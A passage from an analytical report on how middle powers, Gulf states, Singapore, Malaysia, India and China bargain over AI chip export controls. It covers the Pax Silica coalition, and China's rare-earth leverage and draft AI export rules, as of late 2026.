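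China can punish suppliers too. In September 2026, during an anti-dumping investigation, it began requiring importers of Japanese dichlorosilane to pay deposits of up to 99.2%, even though Japan leads in the ultrapure form of the chemical. Chan and Yamaguchi link the measure to a wider dispute that began when Japan's prime minister suggested that Japan might intervene militarily if China attacked Taiwan.

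A further difficulty is that private companies control most of these chokepoints, and they usually want Washington's permission for a particular shipment. SK Hynix has little reason to risk its Dalian plant so that Seoul can influence the rules for frontier AI. *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reports that both Korean companies are increasing equipment spending at their Chinese plants through 2027, although their future access to Western tools is becoming less predictable. The more they invest there, the more they have to lose if Seoul starts a dispute with Washington. Seoul could compensate them for the risk, but it would have to do so before making a threat for the threat to be believable.

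### Buying together

These states might do better together. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes a coalition of Europe, Japan, South Korea and others, based on government purchasing. Each member would commit a fixed share of its purchases in certain categories, over a set period, to suppliers from the coalition. Japanese and Korean companies could compete for European public contracts, and European companies could compete for Japanese and Korean ones. A company with guaranteed orders could borrow against them, then use the data from its first installations to improve its product.

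Government purchasing is far larger than government spending on AI. EU public authorities buy roughly €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year. One percent of that would be €20 billion a year, twice the one-off €10 billion in public money behind the EU's planned AI "gigafactories". Most of the €2 trillion is unrelated to AI, but Brookings argues that governments could redirect existing budgets without agreeing on new taxes or joint debt.

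Brookings proposes that the coalition start with robotics, telecommunications, defence and critical infrastructure. It sees no prospect of matching the American companies in general-purpose models, and China accounted for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations in 2024. The coalition would therefore compete for buyers who care more about security and legal control than about price, such as hospitals and power grid operators. Members would get access to shared computing and intellectual property in return for contributions. Major decisions would need a supermajority, so no single member could block them.

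The plan could give middle powers influence over the rules that suppliers must follow, such as a requirement to let customers move their data to another provider. It offers less help with export controls. Noetra, the Japanese industrial AI project that Brookings suggests as a starting point, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which remain under American jurisdiction. Brookings also advises against using chipmaking equipment and memory as leverage, because that would invite a confrontation. This advice is sensible if the aim is resilience, but following it would give up the coalition's best means of changing an American rule.

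Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, set out a wider range of options:

- Specialise in a part of the supply chain that others need, as Taiwan and the Netherlands have.
- Align with one superpower in return for access, as the UAE has with the United States.
- Share infrastructure, regulation and bargaining with other states, as EU members do.
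- Hedge by combining technology from several countries with some domestic capacity, as Japan does.

A state can combine these strategies, as Japan does by both specialising and hedging. Chatham House recommends that specialised states trade what they make for guaranteed long-term access to advanced models or computing power. But a company that gives such a guarantee must still obey its own government. In June 2026 an American export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until Washington lifted the controls, according to Brookings. A supply contract would not have preserved a Japanese or Korean customer's access.

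### What could break a coalition

Coalition members would compete for the same chips, because Noetra, Europe's gigafactories and Korea's model developers all need advanced processors, and each large order makes other buyers wait longer. Liu favours small coalitions built on complementary strengths. Dutch lithography, Japanese materials and Korean memory do complement each other, but the members lack much the same things. Brookings suggests joint purchasing and shared stockpiles of chips, which could ease the problem if members agreed beforehand who would be served first in a shortage.

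Washington could also offer members separate deals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three suppliers would each gain 3 from a changed rule, but only if all of them held out. Washington privately offers each one an exemption worth 2. If a state thinks each of its two partners has an 80% chance of holding out, independently of the other, the chance that both will is 64%. Holding out is then worth 3 × 0.64, or 1.92, so the state takes the exemption, even though it trusts its partners fairly well and all three would gain more by holding out together.

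The American system makes separate deals easy, because Commerce issues licences to individual companies and the MATCH Act would assess each ally separately. Brookings expects Washington to threaten restrictions on advanced chips, or to use security relationships to discourage countries from joining the coalition. Washington could also object that the coalition duplicates Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain group to which Japan and South Korea already belong. Binding procurement contracts would help members resist this pressure, since a member that left would lose its sales to the others. But the contracts would have to be worth more than the American offer. Japan and South Korea have also not always trusted each other with their technology, as their 2019 dispute over chipmaking chemicals showed.

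Poorer states may get little from such a coalition. In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called on middle powers at Davos to help rebuild the international order. SAIIA's *Whose Middle Power Moment?* objects that Carney did not make clear whether he meant only the usual Western group or also countries such as Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia, which had a very different relationship to the old order. It warns of "partnerships of misrecognition", in which members use the same words but expect different things. The ideas are also older than the speech suggests, since Latin American thinkers and the Non-Aligned Movement were discussing strategic autonomy decades ago.

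SAIIA's article is about world order in general, but the objection applies well to Brookings' plan. Brookings names Canada, India, the United Kingdom, Australia and the Nordic countries as possible later members, but no country from Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia. Giving access in return for contributions would also favour states that already have money and industry. A poorer state could still qualify by contributing energy, data or market access, but it would join a system whose priorities others had chosen. SAIIA finds that Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia cooperate best on specific issues, including critical minerals, rather than on the basis of a shared identity. A deal that exchanged minerals for computing power and a vote on how to allocate it would probably attract them more than an invitation to join the middle powers.

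## What have states that buy chips won in return for compliance?

States that buy chips have mostly won shipments, and in one case only an agreement to keep talking. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia did best, with licences for tens of thousands of advanced chips. India can buy chips without a licence, but it could do so before it joined any American coalition. Malaysia and Singapore tightened their own controls, but the United States still imposed chip licence requirements on both countries in November 2026. In all of these cases, access to the chips depends on American rules.

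| Buyer | What it offered | What it received | Whose text governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | Capital, energy, land and distance from Chinese suppliers | Licences for up to 35,000 top Nvidia chips for one company in each country | US licences and their conditions |
| Malaysia | A permit for re-exporting US AI chips, and a promise to align with US controls | Tariff terms, and perhaps some extra time before it needed licences | Malaysian law for re-exports, US rules for imports |
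| India | A large market, and membership of a US-led coalition | Continued access without a licence | US rules, which leave India off the licence list |
| Singapore | Investigations, help with checks on chip use, and membership of the same coalition | An agreement to work out "trusted access" | US rules |

### The Gulf: capital, energy and land

The UAE's bargain began with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI firm whose chairman is the country's national security adviser. G42 used Huawei equipment and held stakes in Chinese technology companies, and American officials feared that US technology could reach China through it. In December 2023, G42's chief executive told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. G42's investment arm also sold its Chinese holdings. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its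 board, and the two companies gave the American and Emirati governments binding assurances about security.

G42 therefore gave up part of its outside option before it had the chips, which looks like a poor tactic under the bargaining model. It seems to have worked for two reasons. Washington's main objection to selling was the risk of leaks to China, and G42's break with Chinese suppliers weakened that objection. The Gulf states could also go back to Huawei later. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, argued in 2025 that refusing to sell to them would push them towards China.

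The main agreements came in May 2025, when President Trump toured the Gulf. Saudi Arabia pledged to invest $600 billion in the United States, and Nvidia agreed to supply HUMAIN, the new state-backed AI company, with 18,000 of its GB300 chips as a first phase. The UAE and the United States announced a planned five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 would build it, and American companies would run much of the computing. According to the Commerce Department, the UAE also promised to align its national security regulations further with American ones, and to pay for data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

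Reuters reported that a preliminary deal would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth, or 100,000, would go to G42 and the rest to American companies. Each shipment still needed a licence. The first large licences went to American companies. Microsoft said Commerce licensed it in September 2025 to ship the equivalent of 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to the UAE. Two months later, Commerce authorised exports of up to 35,000 GB300s, or their equivalent, to each of G42 and HUMAIN.

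For G42, that was about a third of the annual share Reuters had reported. It was still large by the standard of the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, which would have allowed a whole middle-tier country 790 million TPP. If a GB300 has at least the 40,000 TPP of Nvidia's previous generation, 35,000 of them come to at least 1.4 billion TPP, or at least 1.75 times that limit.

It's harder to say how much of this the Gulf governments won by bargaining. Nvidia and the American cloud companies wanted the sales too. The licences for G42 and HUMAIN were also the same size, although G42 had spent about two years cutting its ties to China and building a compliance system, while HUMAIN was six months old. If compliance had set the volume, G42 should have received more. The equal figures suggest that Washington had decided on a policy for the Gulf, and that both states had met some minimum standard to benefit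 from it.

Both states remain in the country groups that need licences. They have won very large exemptions, but the rule hasn't changed. An official in Washington can still refuse the next licence after the data centre is built and the money spent. The UAE has probably made refusal more damaging to the United States by hosting American companies, which would also lose computing capacity.

### Did G42 help write the standard?

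Commerce made the two licences conditional on what it called rigorous security and reporting requirements. It did not publish the detailed terms, but an earlier licence gives an idea of them. In late 2024 Commerce reportedly let Microsoft send chips to a facility in the UAE on condition that the company kept out people from countries under a US arms embargo.

G42 says it handles controlled American technology under its own compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment, which it cited when it received its licence. This system may be a more interesting achievement than obtaining the chips. Regulators often know less than operators about running a secure data centre, so if a buyer works out a practical method of tracking chips and screening customers, officials could copy it. Büthe and Mattli's theory of standards would predict this kind of influence, which comes from expertise and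 early involvement.

To show that this happened, someone would need to find a procedure that G42 used first and American officials later required of others. HUMAIN's licence is a good place to look because Commerce issued it at the same time as G42's. If HUMAIN had to adopt a control that G42 invented, then an Emirati company helped write a rule that binds a Saudi one. The public record doesn't establish this. The known sequence suggests the opposite, since American concerns and the 2024 assurances came first and G42 built a system to satisfy them.

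The November 2026 rule is further evidence that G42's compliance system has not greatly influenced American rules. Its exclusion for American-owned data centres in the five newly listed countries does not cover foreign companies, however good their compliance systems. If G42's approach had become the general standard, an operator could probably qualify by proving that its data centre was secure, whoever owned it. G42's system may still affect individual licences, but for now it looks like a way of meeting American terms with some choice over how to do so.

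### Malaysia: a permit and a promise

In July 2025 Malaysia offered its own enforcement when its trade ministry began requiring a permit to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country. Companies must also notify the authorities 30 days ahead. The ministry used the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which lets the government control goods outside its official list if it suspects misuse. The requirement came ten days after Bloomberg reported that Washington was drafting chip restrictions on Malaysia and Thailand.

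Malaysia wrote this rule to protect another country's export controls, so the rule belongs near the bottom of the scale of influence. It may have delayed the US restrictions, which Washington imposed 16 months later, but disagreements within the US government could explain the delay equally well.

In October 2025 Malaysia went further and signed a trade agreement with the United States. One clause commits it to align with unilateral American export controls and to stop its companies from undermining them. This is a broad promise, because Washington can change those controls at any time and Malaysia would have to follow. In return, Malaysia mainly got a 19% tariff rate with exemptions for many of its products.

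The agreement had not entered into force by February 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind those tariffs did not authorise them. The ruling removed much of what Malaysia stood to gain from the agreement, whose standing has been in doubt since. Even if the clause never binds Malaysia, its experience shows the risk of exchanging a lasting commitment on export controls for relief from a tariff that a court may overturn.

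When the new American rule arrived, Malaysia was still trying to find out whether chips imported into the country had since left it. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that on 13 November 2026 the Malaysian trade ministry said it was checking this with customs, along with whether any such exports were legal. Some of those chips may have left before the permit existed, but a permit only helps if officials can detect shipments made without one.

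Indonesia had also cooperated. Earlier in 2026, Ang writes, its officials raided the local subsidiary of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, in an inquiry the FBI had requested. They found server racks with the processors missing. Three days after Malaysia's announcement, the Commerce Department placed Indonesia and Malaysia on the same list as Thailand and Brazil. Cooperation did not keep either country off the list, though it may still help them when they apply for licences.

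### India: access before membership

India had less reason to offer concessions in return for chips, because it does not need a licence to buy them. The government rents its shared processors to researchers and start-ups for a subsidised price of about 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. This makes computing affordable, but most of the processors are American designs, so the scheme gives India few alternatives if the US government restricts supply.

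India has sought that supply as part of wider trade talks. In February 2025 Trump and Prime Minister Narendra Modi agreed to draw up a roadmap for building American AI infrastructure in India. A year later the two governments announced a trade framework that included more trade in graphics processors. India then joined Pax Silica, the US-led coalition on AI supply chains, on 20 February 2026, during the AI summit it hosted in New Delhi. *India joins U.S. ‘Pax Silica’ semiconductor alliance easing tariff and energy tensions* (Roy, 2026) links the decision to improved relations.

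Joining the US-led supply chain initiative gives Delhi a chance to help shape the global AI order, according to an expert cited in Arab News' *India joins US-led initiative to build secure technology supply chains powering AI* (2026). There is little sign of this yet. Washington had dropped the Diffusion Rule, and with it the planned limits on India, nine months before India signed. Commerce left India off its November 2026 list, which might be a benefit of membership. But it listed Singapore, which was also a member, so membership can't be enough on its own. More likely, American officials see India as a less important smuggling route.

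### What Pax Silica is

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply of minerals, energy, chips and other inputs for AI. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF, lists the first seven signatories as the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories. A June list in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) includes the UAE, Qatar, the Philippines, Kazakhstan, Argentina and the EU. Saudi Arabia, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil were not on it.

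Members of Pax Silica sign a common declaration and can also make individual agreements with Washington. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, calls this a hub-and-spoke model and considers its flexibility an advantage because the United States can draw on what each partner does best. The partners benefit less from this flexibility, because if each deals mainly with Washington, they have few occasions to agree on a common demand.

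The December declaration, which NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reprints, comes closest to promising chips in its statement that the signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. It sets no volumes or deadlines and does not define a trusted partner. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs Pax Silica, said members must be "fundamentally aligned with the United States on broader geopolitical issues". When journalists asked about members' obligations, he mentioned information sharing and gave few other details, according to Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China*.

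#### Someone changed the text

The *Pax Silica Declaration* exists in at least two versions. The one on a Lithuanian government website is milder than the one NE Global reprinted, and presumably later, since Lithuania did not take part in the launch.

| Subject | Version from the launch | Version on the Lithuanian site |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump | Recalls his call for American leadership | Does not mention him |
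| Dependencies to reduce | "Coercive" | "Excessive" |
| Overcapacity | "State-backed" | No adjective |
| Enforcement of national policies | "Coordinating" it | "Cooperation" on it |
| Who should not control sensitive technology | "Countries or entities of concern" | Names no one |
| Data centres and networks | "Only trusted" ones | "Trusted" ones |

All the changes make the text easier to sign for a government that trades heavily with China or wants to keep control of its own export policy. They are evidence that someone outside the State Department influenced the wording, though it isn't clear who. European governments are plausible candidates. Euronews' *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* (2026) reports that France and several others had asked whether Pax Silica could limit the EU's freedom over export controls and investment screening. Agence Europe's *EU Member States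 set to authorise Commission* reports that the European Commission gave member states guarantees about how the initiative would work. The Commission signed for the EU on 25 June 2026.

That success was limited. After consulting the State Department, the Commission confirmed that the declaration is a political statement and not legally binding. Softening a sentence in it was therefore much easier than changing a licence requirement would be.

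#### The San Francisco Declaration

Ten members went further on 15 November 2026, at a meeting that Helberg convened in San Francisco. Seven are geographically non-Western: India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE. Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States also signed.

The signatories of the San Francisco Declaration want to protect two categories of assets, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). The first is sensitive technology, which includes software, materials, know-how and manufacturing capacity whose theft or transfer could give a hostile actor a military or economic advantage. The second is critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy networks and communications systems. They also call for stronger enforcement of national policies that protect both. The declaration refers to AI as "Super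 Intelligence", the US administration's official name for all AI since September 2026.

It proposes five working groups, on:

- policies that favour innovation
- the use of AI in important economic sectors
- cooperation across the AI supply chain
- "safe harbours" and supply chain security hubs
- AI security and resilience

None of these specifically concerns who may buy chips, although the last could discuss it. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) also points out that the declaration imposes no treaty-like duties and that any particular measure will depend on later decisions by the members.

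The State Department convened the meeting and released the text, so it very probably wrote the first draft. Seven non-Western states signed, but that doesn't show that any of them contributed to the text. The wording is at least closer to the milder December text than to the original. According to Times of Oman, it calls for reducing "excessive" dependencies, and Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes that it does not name China. But it still addresses economic coercion, so the softening is limited.

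#### Money and cargo checks

Pax Silica has so far produced few projects. In March 2026 the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. The plan also relies on foreign capital. Bean lists proposed investment from SoftBank of Japan, Temasek of Singapore and Mubadala of the UAE, so these countries would help finance the fund as well as buy chips.

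A cargo-checking scheme could eventually matter more for chip rules. The State Department has offered up to $50 million for a "Silicon Highway" that would begin in Panama. It would verify shipments cryptographically, use AI to judge which are risky, and let approved shippers through faster. Bean suggests that this tracking could help enforce export controls on AI chips. The department has left applicants to propose the technical standard, so other countries could still influence it. A state with a large port and good customs engineers could try to get its own methods adopted. Companies that the system wrongly marks as risky would also need somewhere to appeal.

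The United States has already won support for its general approach to regulation. In June 2026, 35 countries, including India, signed a separate statement on AI opportunity. Helberg described it as an endorsement of a "pro-growth and pro-innovation" regulatory approach, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Among 35 Nations In US-Led Push For Trusted Ai Supply Chains* (2026). The signatories were not guaranteed chips in return.

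#### China's objection

China's foreign ministry responded to the San Francisco Declaration by calling AI a common asset of humanity and saying that countries should not form exclusive blocs or draw ideological lines. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, also argues that excluding China would raise costs and deprive other countries' companies of a large market, because AI products combine software, manufacturing and customers from many regions.

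The cost argument has some force, particularly for Japan and South Korea, whose chip companies sell a lot to China. But the article calls the coalition's principles "feeble" compared with the AI industry's deep globalisation. If they are that weak, they can't do much damage to supply chains. American export controls do impose the kind of cost the article describes, but they would exist without Pax Silica.

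### Singapore: a test of membership

Singapore, a member of Pax Silica from the beginning, signed the San Francisco Declaration on a Sunday. The next day, the US Commerce Department released the rule that made Singapore subject to chip licences. If membership gave a state influence over chip rules, Singapore's treatment under this rule should have reflected it.

The immediate cause was a scandal over Megaspeed, the Singapore-based company whose Indonesian office officials had raided. It allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chip shipments to Chinese firms, which it denies. Nvidia's chief executive resigned on 12 November over his links to Megaspeed. *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules* (Stan, 2026), citing Semafor, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had put off adding Singapore to the list several times before his department was criticized.

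Those delays might be a sign of influence. Singapore's diplomats, its role in Pax Silica or the roughly 6,000 American companies based there may have given Lutnick a reason to wait. But the report does not explain his motives, and chip sellers would also have wanted a delay. Whatever protected Singapore was gone after a week of bad publicity in Washington.

#### Asking for "trusted access"

Two Singaporean ministries responded to the new US rules on AI chip exports within hours. They said they were studying the rules, talking to affected companies, and exploring with American officials "how to facilitate trusted access for Singapore companies". They also said that Singapore did not condone companies using Singapore to get around other countries' export controls (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). The emphasis on Singapore's own companies makes sense because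 the rules let American cloud providers there avoid the licences that their local competitors need.

The digital minister, Josephine Teo, was in San Francisco that week and said she had spoken with Christopher Landau, the US deputy secretary of state. She asked people to look at the whole relationship between the two countries and "not just one part of it, at one point in time" (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). On 17 November she also met Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce.

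Prime Minister Lawrence Wong made the most useful offer. He told Singaporean journalists on the same day that his country could help the United States check how companies in Singapore use the chips (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). Washington needs this help because its inspectors can't easily find out who is using a foreign data centre. *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed* (CNA, 2026) reports that Wong also said that most chips recorded as sold to Singapore only pass through it, and that the country could manage the effects of the rule. If he is right, the licences threaten Singapore's business as a trading hub more than its own supply of computing power.

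In return, Singapore could ask for American help with its own chip investigations, which include one involving Super Micro, a US server company. Its home affairs ministry says that American law enforcement agencies did little to assist these investigations despite repeated requests. If the two governments agreed to exchange evidence, Singapore would get that help and its checks would be more useful to Washington.

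By 18 November, Singapore and the United States had agreed to follow up on arrangements for continued trusted access, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026). A CNA video the same day was headlined *Arrangements in place to continue access to advanced US chips amid cutback* (2026), but its description mentions only an agreement to work them out. In early December the rule still applied to Singapore as written.

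#### Why membership helped so little

Part of the explanation is that Singapore's membership gave it contacts in the State Department, which runs Pax Silica, while the Commerce Department issued the chip rule and handles the licences. Even if a working group under Helberg agreed that Singapore is a trusted partner, Commerce could still consider it a smuggling risk.

Singapore also had little leverage. If it left Pax Silica in protest, it would still need the licences and would probably find them harder to get. The UAE is in a similar position, since it signed the same declaration and also needs licences. It got its largest known allocation of chips in November 2025, the month before Pax Silica began, and Saudi Arabia got the same amount without being a member. Money, energy and a willingness to host American companies seem to have mattered much more than membership.

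Membership may still have helped Teo get a meeting at Commerce the day after the rule came out. Its value should be easier to judge in the next few months, because Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil face the same licence requirement and were not on the June list of members. If Singapore's companies get faster approvals or a standing authorisation, and equally careful companies in those four countries do not, membership will look more valuable than it does now. If all five countries get similar terms, the more likely explanation will be that Washington wanted better checks and was willing to offer those terms to anyone who could provide them.

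## Can China write rules that others must follow?

In 2025 China used minerals as leverage to get Washington to suspend a general export rule, which no chip supplier or buyer has clearly managed. The suspension depends on a trade truce that the two governments now renew for a couple of months at a time. The deal left American limits on AI chips in place, and they have since become stricter. China's own chips, free models and AI laws have mostly given other countries more choices while putting few obligations on them.

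### Rare earths and the American template

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals used in magnets, lasers and chipmaking equipment. China mines most of the world's supply and refines more than 90% of it, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Since April 2025, China has required its exporters to get a licence for each sale of seven of these metals, including the dysprosium and terbium in high-performance magnets.

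China announced a much broader set of controls that October, just after the United States expanded its own. On 29 September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to any company in which blacklisted firms together own at least half. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) announced its new rules ten days later, according to *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*, by the trade scholar Cui. Ten days is very little time to write the six notices, and Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, traces their legal basis to regulations that Beijing issued in October 2024, so officials may have had much of the package ready.

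White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* describes this as the first time MOFCOM had applied its export controls outside China. A foreign company would have needed Beijing's permission to ship certain goods from one foreign country to another. Suppose a German company wanted to sell magnets to a Korean customer. It would have gone through much the same steps as an exporter of chips under American law:

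1. Check the list. The notices name the goods and technologies they cover, as the American control list does.
2. Measure the Chinese content. Listed goods made abroad needed a licence if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). In a magnet assembly worth $10,000, that is $10. American law usually ignores American content below 25%, which would be $2,500.
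3. Find out how the goods were made. Listed goods also needed a licence if a foreign factory had produced them with certain Chinese rare-earth technologies. This is the Chinese version of the foreign direct product rule.
4. Identify the buyer and its owners. The Chinese restrictions on blacklisted firms also reached companies that those firms owned by half or more, the same share as in the American rule.
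5. Ask what the goods are for. MOFCOM planned a closer review of anything connected with advanced chips, or with AI that might have military uses.

As written, the Chinese rule was stricter than the American one it copied. Enforcing it would have been difficult, because a finished magnet does not show whose ore went into it. But companies took it seriously. ASML was preparing for disruption and lobbying Dutch and American officials, according to a source quoted by Geopolitechs.

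China has also copied the American blacklist. In June 2026 it barred exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to ten US entities, according to China Daily's *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). A week later MOFCOM (2026) added 20 Japanese entities, including the National Institute for Defense Studies, to the same list.

### What the truce exchanged

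The controls on foreign-made goods were due to begin on 1 December 2025 but never did. In November BIS suspended its ownership rule for a year, and China suspended all six notices. Both suspensions were part of a wide-ranging deal between Trump and Xi, so it is impossible to say exactly how much China's mineral controls contributed to the American decision. Still, this is the best evidence so far of a non-Western state blocking an American export rule. The rule was already in force, the Chinese pressure came before the suspension, and the suspension applied equally to everyone the rule covered. It is hard to see why Washington would otherwise have suspended a rule it had published six weeks earlier.

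In exchange, China gave up controls that were a month old. Both governments returned roughly to their positions of September 2025, and each kept its older and more important rules: China's licences for seven rare earths and the United States' licences for advanced chips. After the leaders met in Beijing in May 2026, the White House said that China would "address U.S. concerns" about shortages of minerals such as yttrium and neodymium, but Financial News (2026), a Korean newspaper, points out that there was no specific agreement on them.

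Writing a harsh rule in order to trade it away works only if buyers believe that the state would enforce the rule and that they could not quickly find another supplier. Few states have anything like China's position in rare earths, so the tactic would be hard for most others to copy. China's own position will weaken if buyers finance mines and refineries elsewhere.

The truce is also being renewed for shorter periods. China first suspended its new rare earth controls for a year. On 9 November 2026, the day before the suspension ran out, Beijing extended it by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Fitzgerald's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026) reports that both governments formalised the extension before their leaders met again. MOFCOM's *公布调整实施商务部公告2024年第46号的决定*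 (2025) paused a separate restriction, on mineral sales to the United States alone, until 27 November 2026. The ministry has since extended that pause to 27 January 2027, according to The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026).

The Chinese rule would have bound the German magnet maker and its Korean customer, but a deal between two other governments spared them. Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026) notes that the suspended package still includes the measures on foreign-made goods, so those measures could return in January without either company's government having any say.

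### Draft controls on AI itself

On 16 October 2026 the Chinese ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of exports that China prohibits or restricts. Twenty-three of them concern AI, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Companies cannot export prohibited technologies and need permission to export restricted ones.

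The prohibited group includes models trained on what China classes as core national data, and high-performance AI agents built for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in many steps, using other software as it goes.) The restricted group is much wider. 荣智慧 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the Chinese magazine 南风窗, sets out the tests for models. A model's core technology is restricted if the model meets any one of three conditions:

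- its training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

The first threshold is the one the United States used in the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, which also exempted published weights. BIS formally dropped that control one month after China proposed its own. Unlike anything in the American chip rules, the ranking test moves with the frontier. A limit fixed in operations or TPP covers more and more ordinary systems as the technology improves, while a top-ten test always covers ten models. The ministries would have to decide whose ranking to use.

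The rule covers an agent system that meets any one of several tests. One is breaking a job into a chain of at least 20 subtasks, with 80% accuracy in the planning and 90% success in the subtasks. Another is coordinating at least 60 agents at once, and a third is using at least 200 outside tools, again with minimum success rates. These thresholds are not very high for 2026, so the rule could cover many commercial products.

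#### What stays outside

The draft would still let foreigners use Chinese AI through an app, a website or a programming interface. It covers selling or licensing the technology abroad, transferring control of a company to foreigners, and installing a restricted, unpublished model on servers overseas. It exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers. The table applies these tests to four Chinese models, following 荣智慧's account.

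| Model | Parameters | Weights | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Over 2 trillion | Open version available | Little, for the open version |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Over 2 trillion | Open version available | Little, for the open version |
| ERNIE 5.0 | Over 2 trillion | Closed | Permission needed to install it abroad |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Fully open | Little, although it ranks in the top ten |

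The exemption protects technology that is already public but gives less protection to future models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that open-source exports would get simplified licensing, which suggests that a developer might still need approval before publishing a new model above the thresholds. Officials had considered stricter controls. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, which predates the draft, describes closed-door talks since June 2026 on options ranging from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, three of the main developers, took part.

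China's Ministry of Commerce calls the revision routine and says it is not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The ministries had not announced a final version by early December. In the meantime, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, so Beijing is already learning which companies plan to transfer which technologies, similar to Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect.

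#### The Manus case

China has already shown that it can stop a foreign company from acquiring AI technology developed there. Manus, a start-up that became well known for its AI agent in early 2025, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer. In December, Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks. According to 荣智慧, the office that reviews foreign investment prohibited the deal in April 2026 and ordered the parties to undo it, and Manus announced in August that it was independent again.

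So an American company gave up a Singapore-based one because of a Chinese decision. Washington treats a Singapore office according to whether its parent company is Chinese, and Beijing based its decision on where engineers had developed the technology, even though the company had its headquarters in Singapore. Singapore, like any government that wants to attract AI companies by being neutral ground, therefore cannot promise them much protection from either superpower's rules.

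### Doing without American chips

China would have more leverage if it could do without American chips, and its government has at times behaved as if it could. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that a year later, chips Washington had licensed for sale to China were still not shipping. Either government could be responsible for that delay, since American conditions can also hold up a sale.

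If Beijing is refusing the chips, it is giving up computing power now so that Chinese chipmakers have customers. In the bargaining model, that makes sense if China's outside option is already better than accepting the chips and their conditions, or if early sales will improve that option enough to make up for the lost computing power. The available figures fit the second explanation better. Epoch AI estimates that China has about 10% of the world's AI compute but 18% of its chips, which implies that the average chip in China has about half the performance of the average chip elsewhere. Huawei's output also remains tiny compared with Nvidia's.

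Turning down licensed chips has also hurt China less than it seems to. Smuggled chips may make up about a third of its compute, and its developers could rent American chips in Malaysia and elsewhere. The US rule of November 2026 is meant to block large rentals. If it succeeds, refusing licensed chips will hurt China much more, and Beijing may have to choose between helping Huawei and helping its model developers.

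Huawei's chips have probably already helped other states bargain with Washington. David Sacks treated Chinese chips as a real alternative when he argued that refusing to sell to the Gulf would push it towards China. But Chinese companies could use most of what Huawei makes, so a Gulf state that turned to Huawei might wait years for a large cluster. Washington may eventually recognise this and concede less.

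### Models that anyone can download

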